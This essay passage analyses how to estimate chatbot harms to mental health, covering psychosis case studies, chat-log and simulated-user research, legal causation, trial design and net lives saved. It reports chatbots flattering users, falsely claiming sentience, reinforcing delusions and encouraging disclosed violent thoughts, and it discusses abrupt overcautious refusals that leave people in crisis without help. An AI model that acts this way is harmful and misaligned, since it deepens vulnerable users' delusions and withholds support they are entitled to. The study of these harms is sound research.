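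Chatbots clearly add cases only if they trigger the illness. If they just supply its content or attract people who are already unwell, they may add none, although the chat logs could look just as disturbing.

Because unwell people are drawn to chatbots, a study could greatly overestimate how many cases chatbots cause. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 22% of the elevated-risk group used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group. If people about to have a first episode used chatbots as heavily as the elevated-risk group, and everyone else as heavily as the low-risk group, heavy users would have about 2.5 times the risk of other users even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

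The explanations can also be true together. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) calls it equally plausible that a psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then makes the condition worse.

Bergson and colleagues tried to sort their 28 Vanderbilt patients along similar lines. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients, become the object of the delusion in 6, and brought on new symptoms in 3 previously healthy people. One patient fit no category. Of the 17 patients having their first psychotic episode, at least 14 were therefore outside the group whose new symptoms were attributed to the chatbot. Most or all of them seemed to have had symptoms before the chatbot became involved, or AI was only the subject of their delusion.

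The raters also had a category for cases where a chatbot helped build a delusional story over a long exchange. They put nobody in it, which is surprising because many of the best-known cases sound like this. The likely reason is that the raters were reading clinicians' notes, which rarely record who said what.

### When a chatbot brings an episode forward

The two formulas count only excess cases, which can leave out people whom an exposure has harmed, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in 1988. They called a case "etiologic" if the exposure helped to cause it. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains that an excess case is an etiologic case in which the person would otherwise have stayed well until the end of the study. If a study runs until December and a chatbot makes someone fall ill in March instead of September, that illness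 is an etiologic case but not an excess one.

The attributable fraction can be zero even when the exposure caused every case among the exposed. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives a hypothetical example of two exposed people, each with an unexposed twin. One exposed person dies during the study, and her twin dies later in the study. The other pair survive. By the end, one person in each group has died, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, even though the exposure brought about the only death among the exposed.

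National statistics could mislead us in the same way. Suppose a country has a steady 1,000 first episodes a year, and chatbots start to bring half of them forward by three months. In the first year, the total rises to 1,125, because about 125 episodes that would have happened early the next year happen in this one instead. After that, the total returns to 1,000, because each year about 125 episodes move into the previous year and another 125 move in from the next. The statistics would show only one unusual year, even though chatbots were still hastening 500 episodes a year.

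The harm depends on how much earlier people become ill. Three months may matter little to someone of 50, but a student who becomes ill at 19 instead of 24 may never finish a degree. Earlier onset doesn't add to the total number of cases, so counting healthy years lost would be more informative.

Worsened episodes are an even bigger problem for the formulas, because incidence leaves them out. Amplified symptoms were the largest category at Vanderbilt, so an attributable fraction based on incidence could miss most of the harm that Bergson and colleagues found. To capture it, researchers would need to measure days in the hospital, relapses or the duration of delusions.

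*Causal models in epidemiology* concludes that the usual methods generally underestimate, by an unknown amount, the share of cases that an exposure helped to cause. A low attributable fraction for chatbots would therefore be poor evidence that they do little harm to people already on their way to becoming patients, though it would be good evidence that they create few new patients.

### The randomized trial

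In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In the OpenAI and MIT study mentioned earlier, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three ways of using the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything the person liked).

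The conditions made only small differences. After adjustment for time spent, people using either voice were slightly less lonely than those using text, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent.

Journalists reported that heavier users did worse, but this result did not come from the randomized part of the study. Participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they had started. However, they may have talked more because their month was going badly.

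The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people fell slightly over the study, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The trial provides almost no evidence about psychosis, and it wasn't meant to. At the rate Jongsma and colleagues found, 981 people would have about 0.02 first episodes in four weeks, so researchers would have to run the trial about 50 times to expect one. The average participant also used the chatbot for just over five minutes a day, while the UCSF patient was using one intensively after 36 hours without sleep.

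### The chat logs of people who became deluded

Moore and colleagues studied much heavier users. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some of these people came through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, and some had already appeared in the news. The logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. A language model labeled the messages using 28 categories, and its agreement with human raters on a sample was moderate (0.57, where 1 is perfect).

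Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots wrongly presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and more than 80% of chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

These logs are the best evidence so far of what chatbots wrote to people experiencing delusions, and they make it hard to argue that the chatbots played no part. But Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so they had no comparison group. If 80% of a chatbot's messages to someone planning a kitchen are also flattering, sycophancy can't explain why one user became deluded and the other didn't. It could still explain why there are so many cases, just as smoking would still cause many lung cancers in Rose's example of a world where everyone smokes.

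The order of events is unclear too. For example, conversations ran much longer after a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, but Moore and colleagues say that such messages could promote excessive use or result from it.

The researchers have released their labeling tool, so others could apply it to the logs of heavy users who stayed well. If claims of sentience were equally common in those logs, they would look less important as a cause. If they were rare, the next step would be to check whether, in the logs of users who were harmed, they usually came before or after the first delusional message.

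### Tests with simulated users

Tests on models solve the comparison problem. Researchers can send the same messages to two models, so any consistent difference in the replies must come from the models. But these tests don't show how the replies affect a person.

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, took 18 reported cases of severe harm and varied the person's age, sex, income and circumstances to produce 2,160 scenarios. They ran each scenario on four models, including GPT-5. Of the replies an AI judge classified, it rated 37% as making the simulated user's situation worse and 53% as improving it. Because every scenario was based on a case of severe harm, the 37% does not apply to ordinary conversations. The judge also saw each reply without the earlier conversation, which is an odd way to assess harm that builds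 up over many messages.

Shen and colleagues (2026) also tested how models reply to psychotic prompts, and Nicholls and colleagues (2026) examined how the earlier conversation affects a model's response to delusional messages. In simulations that Bergson and colleagues cite, GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusional premise. This fits Transluce's finding that newer models reinforce delusions less often.

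Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, tested a possible mechanism. (A *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other.) They ran 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other playing the chatbot. Paranoia in each increased paranoia in the other. The experiment shows that a feedback loop can arise between two language models, but a real person might lose interest and end the conversation instead of growing more suspicious.

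The chat logs and model tests make it likely that some chatbots have worsened some people's delusions. The replies were sycophantic, researchers could reproduce the differences between models, and psychiatrists already advise families not to endorse a patient's delusions. But none of this gives a relative risk, so we can't use it in either formula.

### Cases after the release of GPT-4o

Vanderbilt recorded about one case every four months before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and about one a month afterward.

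Bergson and colleagues note that the timing coincides with GPT-4o's sycophancy, but say their design can't establish causation. ChatGPT's growth could explain much of the rise even if the risk per user never changed, because it had about 4.5 times as many weekly users in February 2026 as in August 2024. The notes name ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, so some of the patients may never have used GPT-4o.

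2025 offers better dates to test than May 2024. The most sycophantic version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days that April, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August. If GPT-4o was a major cause, cases per user should have fallen in the months after that, even as ChatGPT kept growing. A single hospital seeing about one case a month could not detect such a drop, but a few dozen hospitals might have if they had asked every new patient the same questions.

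### The legal rule of doubled risk

A plaintiff in an American civil case usually has to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. When the evidence comes from studies of groups, some courts have interpreted this standard as a relative risk (*RR*) greater than 2. The attributable fraction among the exposed, (*RR* − 1) / *RR*, is greater than one half only when *RR* is greater than 2, and an exposed patient's illness is then more likely than not an excess case. In 1982 a federal court reasoned this way about people who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination.

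The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, accepts half of the rule. According to *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, a relative risk above 2 is enough to let a jury decide that the exposure caused a plaintiff's disease, provided the studies have found a causal effect. But it is "usually inappropriate" for a court to *require* a doubling. The condition that the effect be causal matters for chatbots because, in the earlier example where unwell people were drawn to them, heavy users had 2.5 times the risk although the chatbots had harmed nobody.

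Greenland and Robins object to the rule for a more basic reason. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) explains that the law treats an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later or not at all. The probability that a chatbot caused a given patient's illness is therefore the share of cases that chatbots either added or hastened (*etiologic* cases), but the formula counts only the added ones (excess cases). Suppose that chatbots add 13,300 first episodes a year and hasten another 130,000. They would have contributed to 143,300 of the 279,300 episodes among users, or 51%, so a court should find for a typical plaintiff even though the relative risk is only 1.05.

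For this reason, *Epidemiological evidence in law* treats the figure from the formula as a minimum. A relative risk above 2 can show that causation is likely, but a lower one doesn't show that causation is unlikely. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* agrees that the risk doesn't have to double for causation to be likely, unless one makes restrictive assumptions about the biology of the disease.

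Lawyers who defend the rule reply that the plaintiff has the burden of proof. Saying that a chatbot might have hastened an illness isn't enough, and nobody has shown that chatbots hasten 130,000 episodes or any other number. I think both sides have a point.

The objection shows that a low relative risk shouldn't end a case, but evidence that the chatbot made a difference is still missing.

An average relative risk is also a poor guide to an unusual user's risk. Suppose that all 13,300 excess cases occur among the 1% of users who talk to a chatbot through the night. These 10 million people would have had 2,660 first episodes anyway, so their relative risk is 6, and 83% of their cases are excess. The relative risk for everyone else is 1. The *Restatement* tells courts to consider such differences in dose, along with a plaintiff's age, health and exposure to other causes.

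Courts also let experts rule out other causes one by one. That works best when doctors know what causes most cases of a disease, and for psychosis they often don't. Ruling out drugs and family history makes the chatbot a more likely cause, but it also makes unidentified causes more likely. In their *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* for American judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) warn that using group studies to decide what caused one person's illness is "beyond the limits of epidemiology," but judges still have to decide.

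### Studies of people who became ill

Better studies could at least give courts and companies an estimate of relative risk to debate. One option is the self-controlled case series, which researchers often use to look for side effects of vaccines. It includes only people who became ill and compares each person's periods of exposure with their own unexposed periods, so genes, childhood and anything else that stays constant can't distort the result.

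Suppose researchers study 1,000 people in the year of their first episode, and periods of heavy chatbot use make up 10% of that year. If chatbots have no effect, about 100 episodes should begin during those periods. If 200 begin then, the rate is 200 / 0.1 during heavy use and 800 / 0.9 the rest of the time, which gives a relative risk of 2.25. Because the method depends on timing, it can also detect episodes that chatbots bring on sooner.

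The weakness is that early psychosis may itself keep people up at night talking to a chatbot, which would produce the same pattern. Researchers could avoid this problem by using changes that patients didn't choose, such as the date a company moved all its users to a new model.

Another approach is to link chat logs to health records. UCSF and Stanford University have planned a study that compares patients' logs with their treatment histories. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose a larger system in which clinicians report suspected cases, patients can donate their transcripts, and researchers link these to hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. They also want to study the immediate effects of a conversation, including how certain users feel and how well they sleep that night. These outcomes are common enough to study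 in a few hundred people.

To estimate a relative risk, researchers would also need logs from similar people who stayed well. If a quarter of the healthy group had used a particular model heavily, about 470 patients and 470 healthy people would be enough to detect a relative risk of 1.5. Detecting a relative risk of 1.05 would take about 35,000 of each. Even then, a small difference in sleep or loneliness between the groups could produce a false effect of that size.

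### A randomized rollout of safeguards

Randomization would remove this problem. A company that has developed a new safeguard could give it to a random half of its users first and compare the two halves a year later. The number of users needed in each half, or arm, is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²,

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the yearly risks without and with the safeguard. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the safeguard cuts the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.000015 / 0.000005², or about 4.7 million users per arm.

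Even with 9.4 million people in the trial, researchers would expect only about 47 cases in one arm and 24 in the other. A service with a million users would need more than nine years to collect as much data, while OpenAI could collect it from less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

| What the trial has to detect | Users per arm for a year |
|---|---|
| A risk of 1 in 100,000 falls by half | 4.7 million |
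| The same risk falls by a fifth | 35 million |
| The risk falls by half, but records include only 15% of cases | 31 million |
| The risk falls by half, but nobody can tell these cases from other first episodes | about 170 million |
| A risk of 1 in 4,000 falls by half, among vulnerable users only | 190,000 |

The fourth row is the most troubling. The figure of 4.7 million assumes that doctors can recognize the cases that chatbots cause. If they can't, the trial must detect a fall from 27.6 to 27.1 first episodes per 100,000 users, because 26.6 would occur without chatbots. Counting only delusions that involve a chatbot would keep the trial small but could give the wrong answer. With a less agreeable model, patients' delusions might involve something else instead, so chatbot-linked delusions could fall by half while just as many people became psychotic.

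The last row shows how much easier the task becomes if a company can identify vulnerable users. It uses the risk from the earlier two-group model, in which 2% of users had 49 times the risk of the others.

Green and colleagues note that researchers can't knowingly expose people to something they suspect is harmful. A company therefore shouldn't make a model more sycophantic for half its users to see who becomes ill. It can add a protection to the current product and phase it in by lottery, as long as experts are unsure whether the protection works. Morrin, Au Yeung and their co-authors suggest comparing levels of sycophancy, but in supervised experiments with people who have agreed to take part. An independent board should watch the results of any large trial and be able to stop it early, since a safeguard could also do harm.

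Privacy is easier to protect in a randomized trial than in a study of chat logs, because nobody has to read the conversations. The company needs to know only which version each person received, and a health agency only who became ill. A separate body could match the two lists with users' consent, delete the names and publish the totals for each group. When researchers need transcripts, Morrin, Au Yeung and their co-authors recommend collecting as little as possible, storing identities separately and keeping the data in secure research facilities with strict limits on access.

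Finding enough people with good health records may be harder. The Nordic countries have national health registers, but only about 28 million inhabitants between them. A trial with 9.4 million users would have to enroll a third of the population, including children. A company would probably need to combine several countries or run the trial for several years. It would have replaced the model by the end of such a long trial, so the safeguard would have to carry over to the next model, as a limit on very long conversations could.

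## Whether the harm chatbots prevent can offset the harm they do

A randomized rollout would measure a chatbot's net effect on suicides, because the same chatbot could prevent some and contribute to others. There is a serious argument that only this net effect matters. If a chatbot keeps 3,000 people alive in a year and contributes to the deaths of 1,000, closing it would lead to 2,000 more deaths that year. A company or regulator that responds only to visible deaths may therefore make choices that cause others that go unnoticed.

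The argument is strongest when people would otherwise have nobody to turn to. Nicholas Jacobson, who develops a therapy chatbot at Dartmouth College, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

### Number needed to help and number needed to harm

Doctors often weigh a treatment by how many people must receive it for one of them to benefit. This *number needed to help*, which medical papers usually call the number needed to treat, is 1 divided by the difference in risk. If a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 4% to 3%, one patient in 100 avoids a heart attack, so the number is 100. The *number needed to harm* is the same calculation for a side effect. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled 24 trials of antidepressants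 in children and teenagers. About 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those on a placebo, so the number needed to harm was about 50. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, so the number for deaths would be far higher.

In a week, 1.5 million users may show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the chatbot kept 1 in 50,000 of them alive that week and contributed to the death of 1 in 150,000, it would prevent 30 deaths and contribute to 10, a net saving of 20 lives a week, or about 1,000 a year. The assumed benefit is small, since 30 is less than 2% of the roughly 1,700 suicides a week that we would expect among a billion users.

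In a second example, nothing changes for those 1.5 million people, but the chatbot also contributes to the deaths of people who had shown no sign of crisis. Their risk is 1 in 20 million a week.

| | Users | Deaths prevented | Deaths contributed to | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example: users in crisis only | 1.5 million | 30 | 10 | 20 fewer deaths |
| Second example: users in crisis | 1.5 million | 30 | 10 | 20 fewer deaths |
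| Second example: everyone else | 998.5 million | 0 | about 50 | 50 more deaths |
| Second example: all users | 1 billion | 30 | about 60 | 30 more deaths |

In the second example, the chatbot causes more deaths than it prevents, even though comparing 50,000 with 20 million makes help seem 400 times as common as harm. The comparison is misleading because the two numbers apply to groups of very different sizes. Real studies could mislead us in the same way, because studies of benefit usually recruit people who are already distressed. They would miss someone like the UCSF patient, who began by asking about her brother.

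### The evidence that chatbots help

The best-known evidence on suicide comes from late 2021, when Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app (*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, 2024). Thirty of them (3%) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

Those reports deserve attention, but they shouldn't be extrapolated to all Replika users. Replika had almost 25 million users, and 3% of them would be about 750,000 people, more than the number who die by suicide worldwide in a year. Most suicide attempts are not fatal, so a prevented attempt is usually not a prevented death. The survey also had no comparison group, and some of the 30 might otherwise have called a friend. It included only people who had used the app for over a month, so it missed anyone who had quit early after a bad experience.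 It also missed anyone who had died. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, rated the survey a high concern for bias. Replika was also very different from today's ChatGPT. It combined an early language model with a library of prepared phrases, some from scripts by clinical psychologists.

The first randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot provides better evidence, though not about suicide. Jacobson and his colleagues gave 106 people four weeks of unlimited access to their chatbot, Therabot, and put 104 others on a waiting list. All had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among the Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. These percentages include improvement that would have happened anyway,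 since people often join a trial when they feel especially bad. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls for larger trials that compare chatbots with another treatment instead of a waiting list.

Researchers also checked Therabot's conversations and were ready to intervene, which nobody does for most ChatGPT users. Michael Heinz, who led the study with Jacobson, said that no generative AI was ready to work entirely on its own in mental health. The two have since founded a company to bring Therabot to the public, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), and more trials are finishing or about to start.

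In a smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. By the end, both chatbot groups scored a little under half a standard deviation lower than the untreated group on one depression questionnaire. On a second depression questionnaire, and on measures of anxiety and well-being, the differences could easily have been due to chance. The therapy app did not clearly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

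The trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and therefore many of the people most likely to be harmed. Its ChatGPT users mostly talked to GPT-4o, the model that told the UCSF patient she wasn't crazy. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve the average user's mood while reinforcing a delusion in one user out of many thousands. A trial with 60 ChatGPT users could detect only the first effect.

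Reviews from 2026 suggest that chatbots modestly improve mood on average. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes a meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 people, in which chatbots reduced depression by about a quarter of a standard deviation and anxiety by about a fifth. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and found a larger average reduction in depression, 0.46 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 1.02 to an increase of 0.10, which includes no effect.

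Results look more impressive in studies without a comparison group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 users of a chatbot trained for mental health. They reported that depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations by ten weeks, but classed 57% of participants as not responding. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, a company that develops such chatbots.

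Evidence about crises is much thinner. Elbarbary and colleagues found only 11 studies of chatbots and suicide, one of which was a pilot randomized trial. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found 66 studies of general-purpose models, but only seven collected data as people used the models. The rest relied on invented cases or old records. Leung and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support using these models for unsupervised crisis response.

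### Why results from therapy tools don't carry over

Apart from the ChatGPT group in the trial by Kuta and colleagues, the measured improvements come mostly from tools built for mental health. In *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that evidence about one type of chatbot, whether a therapy tool, companion app or general assistant, applies to the other two. They make this point specifically about the Replika survey.

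*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026), the review of 119 papers mentioned earlier, describes the same mismatch. Studies of benefit usually involve tools with clinical oversight or special safeguards, while most reports of severe harm concern people who used a general chatbot alone. Subtracting those harms from those benefits would therefore not show the net effect of either kind of use.

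The purpose of a tool also matters. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial at several universities, loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among students who used an AI well-being program. The researchers suspect that the program helped partly because it encouraged students to do things with other people, such as thanking someone. By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used chatbots more intensively for company later had lower well-being, even after adjusting for how they felt at the start. Less time with other people explained only a small part of this link. The study was not randomized, so other changes in these people's lives may explain the result.

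### When caution leaves people alone

If a chatbot does help some people in crisis, a company that stops it from discussing suicide takes that help away. In the first example, a complete refusal would avoid 10 deaths a week but lose the 30 lives the chatbot had been saving.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. About a third had no professional or peer available at the time, and a third feared that people would judge them. One respondent's only source of support was the boyfriend who was the problem. More than half had never tried a helpline, so a chatbot that offered only a phone number might have left many of them without help they were willing to use. Most (79%) were satisfied with the AI. But the respondents had volunteered through a mental health charity, and only four described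 active suicidal thoughts, so the survey shows little about people in the greatest danger.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress a chatbot may cause by suddenly breaking off an emotional conversation. They compare this to a therapist abandoning a patient. They want chatbots to explain their limits early, offer a choice of next steps and help the user prepare to contact someone. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't measure how often such harm occurs. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), based on surveys and interviews with users and mental health professionals, adds that evaluations of a refusal should also consider the user's earlier expectations and what happens after the referral.

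Chatbots differ in what they do when a user turns down a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations run with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through almost all ten refusals, but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of those replies. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, but asked about safety every time. Across all the chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged users to seek help asked what was stopping them. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could comfort someone in the moment but isolate them over the following months. Nobody has tested which approach leads more people to get help.

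It is hard to tell whether caution has backfired, as one case in medicine shows. After the FDA warned that antidepressants could increase suicidal thoughts in young people, prescriptions fell. Some researchers later reported a rise in suicide attempts, but others dispute both the rise and its connection to the warning.

### Prevented deaths leave no record

In the first example, the chatbot saves 30 people a week out of 1.5 million in crisis. As with anyone spared when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, nobody can tell who they are, so a newspaper could not name any of them. It could, however, report each of the 10 deaths, which may leave transcripts that relatives can read and lawyers can file in court.

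Public evidence could therefore look damning even for a chatbot that saved three times as many people as it harmed. It could also make companies too cautious, since a family is less likely to sue over a conversation that a chatbot declined to have. But evidence of prevented deaths would also be missing if the chatbot had saved nobody, so a company can't assume that its chatbot prevents deaths and has reason to look for them with a randomized comparison.

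### What a company owes the person it harms

Adam Raine's parents claim that ChatGPT failed their son in ways OpenAI could have prevented. If they are right, OpenAI wronged him even if the same model saved a hundred other teenagers. His parents therefore do not have to show that ChatGPT does more harm than good overall.

An ambulance service might save thousands of people a year while its vehicles occasionally hit pedestrians. Hardly anyone would want to abolish it, given the lives it saves. But those lives don't excuse the service if an ambulance kills someone because the service skipped a brake repair, since it could have saved the same patients with working brakes.

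The philosopher John Rawls objected to utilitarianism on related grounds. A person may reasonably accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. When one person dies and another is saved, the benefit goes to someone else and does not compensate the person who died.

A defender of the net-effect view can reply that nobody knows in advance who will be harmed. If a chatbot lowers everyone's risk of dying, each user has a reason to want it, including those who are later harmed. This is a good reply when the risk falls for everyone, but not in the second example, where people outside the crisis group face a small added risk and get no protection in return. Someone prone to psychosis might face a much larger increase. The company would be exposing these people to danger to benefit strangers, usually without telling them.

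The duty to individuals is harder to apply when a failure is unavoidable. If no available design could save the 30 without contributing to the 10 deaths, withdrawing the chatbot would protect the 10 but abandon the 30. Some people think a company bears more responsibility for deaths it contributes to than for deaths it fails to prevent. That distinction is less convincing once the company has encouraged people to rely on its chatbot, because withdrawing it is also an action by the company.

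### How medicine handles the same conflict

Vaccines show that a large net benefit does not end a maker's or a government's obligations. The oral polio vaccine protected millions of American children, but it contained a live, weakened virus that paralyzed about one person for every 2.4 million doses. Wild polio stopped spreading in the United States in 1979, while the oral vaccine continued to cause several cases of paralysis a year. In 2000 the country switched entirely to an injected vaccine that cannot cause polio. The good the oral vaccine had done did not justify accepting more of these cases when a safer vaccine could protect children.

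The United States also taxes each vaccine dose to compensate some people injured by vaccines. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. For certain injuries that appear within a set time after vaccination, they don't have to prove causation either. In return, manufacturers are protected from most lawsuits, though regulators can still demand changes or stop a vaccine's use.

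A similar fund for chatbots would be hard to design because suicide and psychosis are common without them. If chatbots raised users' suicide risk by a tenth, a fund that paid the family of every user who died by suicide would pay eleven families for each excess death. A fund that required strong proof of causation would reject many valid claims.

Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, is a closer comparison. It reduces suicidal behavior, but in rare cases it leaves patients with too few white blood cells to fight infection, which can kill them. After eight patients in Finland died in 1975, the manufacturer withdrew the drug in several countries. The FDA approved it in 1989 for patients whom other drugs had failed, provided they had regular blood tests. In 2025 the agency ended the program that enforced the tests, partly because the program was making the drug harder to get, but still recommended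 testing. At each stage regulators had to consider both the deaths the drug might cause and those it might prevent.

Drug companies have to show that a medicine has a benefit before they can sell it, and then report serious side effects. Dohnány and colleagues point out that general chatbots escape the rules for medical devices because companies don't market them as medical products. A company that defends its chatbot by citing the lives it saves is therefore justifying it the way a drug company justifies a medicine, but without having done the trials to support that claim.

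### What both sides can accept

Both sides can agree that a company should fix a known failure if it can do so without losing the benefit. People who care only about the net effect should compare a chatbot with the best version the company could offer, as well as with no chatbot. In the first example, halving the 10 deaths while still saving the 30 people would raise the net saving from 20 lives a week to 25, so the saving of 20 would not justify leaving the model unchanged.

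They can also agree on compensation for people whom a chatbot has harmed. Paying a family doesn't take help away from anyone in crisis, and it gives the company a financial reason to prevent further cases. Both should also want companies to test refusals as carefully as harmful replies, because a company may also owe something to an individual whom its chatbot refuses to help.

They will still disagree about some safeguards. Suppose a new restriction prevents all 10 deaths but drives away so many people in crisis that the chatbot saves only 15 of them instead of 30. The net saving falls from 20 lives a week to 15, so someone who counts only lives would reject the restriction, while someone who gives more weight to the deaths a company contributes to might accept it. A company that claims to face this dilemma would need evidence that its own chatbot prevents suicides and that it would prevent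 fewer under the restriction. No trial has yet shown that a general chatbot prevents suicides.

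## What companies should measure and promise as their user base grows

User growth multiplies both the deaths a chatbot prevents and the deaths it contributes to. When the number of users grows by a factor of *k*, total harm stays level only if the risk per user falls to 1/*k* of its starting value.

| Growth in users | Cut in risk per user that keeps the total level | Total harm after a 65% cut, compared with the start |
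|---|---|---|
| 800 million to 1 billion | 20% | 44% |
| 800 million to 1.2 billion | 33% | 53% |
| Twofold | 50% | 70% |
| 2.86-fold | 65% | 100% |
| Tenfold | 90% | 3.5 times |

The 65% in the last column is OpenAI's reported reduction in bad replies. The column is correct only if harm fell by the same proportion, which nobody has shown.

A small company could easily grow tenfold. ChatGPT can't do so from 800 million users, since that would be roughly everyone alive, but it grew eightfold in the two years before it reached that number. User growth also continues after a one-time 65% cut. ChatGPT went from 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, and at that pace growth would cancel out the cut in two to three years.

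### More messages from each user

People also use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI found that adults sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If harm depends on the number of messages, total harm is users times messages per user times harm per message. With 50% more messages from each person, growth from 800 million to a billion users would require a 47% cut in harm per message, instead of 20%, to keep the total from rising. Tenfold growth in users would require a 93% cut.

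The 50% increase is probably too high for the service as a whole, because a growing service always has many newcomers. If half of the users had just joined and the other half sent 50% more messages, the average user would send only 25% more than a newcomer. The extra messages may also be harmless, since people who try more tasks may just be adding routine ones, such as work on spreadsheets. But if the danger comes mainly from conversations that last all night, those conversations could multiply while the average number of messages per user hardly changed.

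A company can also report whichever rate makes it look better. If harm per message falls by 20% while each user sends 50% more messages, harm per user rises by 20%, but the company could truthfully announce only the fall in harm per message.

### Later adopters

ChatGPT's newer users differ from its early ones. In relative terms, ChatGPT has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and more than half of its active adult users now mainly use a language other than English. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of messages sent by people over 35 is growing in nearly every country, including by more than 10 percentage points over a year in France and Czechia.

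Older newcomers probably lower the average risk of a first psychotic episode, which is most common in young adults, but they may not lower the average risk of suicide. Language could matter too, because companies have tested their safeguards most thoroughly in English. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage growth in their share of ChatGPT users. Advice to call a helpline is also less useful in a country without one.

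New users can change the average risk even if every existing user's risk stays the same. Suppose 800 million users each have a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, for a total of 8,000 cases. Another 200 million people join, each with a risk of 1 in 400,000, and add 500 cases. The average risk falls by 15%, although the number of cases has risen. If the new users' risk were instead 2 in 100,000, the average would rise by 20%, and the company would look careless even though its product hadn't changed.

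Epidemiologists avoid this problem by standardizing. They calculate the rate in each group and then apply those rates to a fixed mix of people. In both examples the standardized rate would stay the same, as it should.

### Air crashes in the 1990s

American aviation planners made the same calculation in 1997. US airlines had about 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, a rate that had hardly changed in two decades while traffic kept growing. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report* (1997) warned that the number of accidents would grow with traffic unless the rate fell. It cited a Boeing projection of almost one airliner crash a week worldwide by 2015. In December, the National Civil Aviation Review Commission's *Avoiding Aviation Gridlock and Reducing the Accident Rate* (1997) predicted a large airliner accident every 7 to 10 days by 2010.

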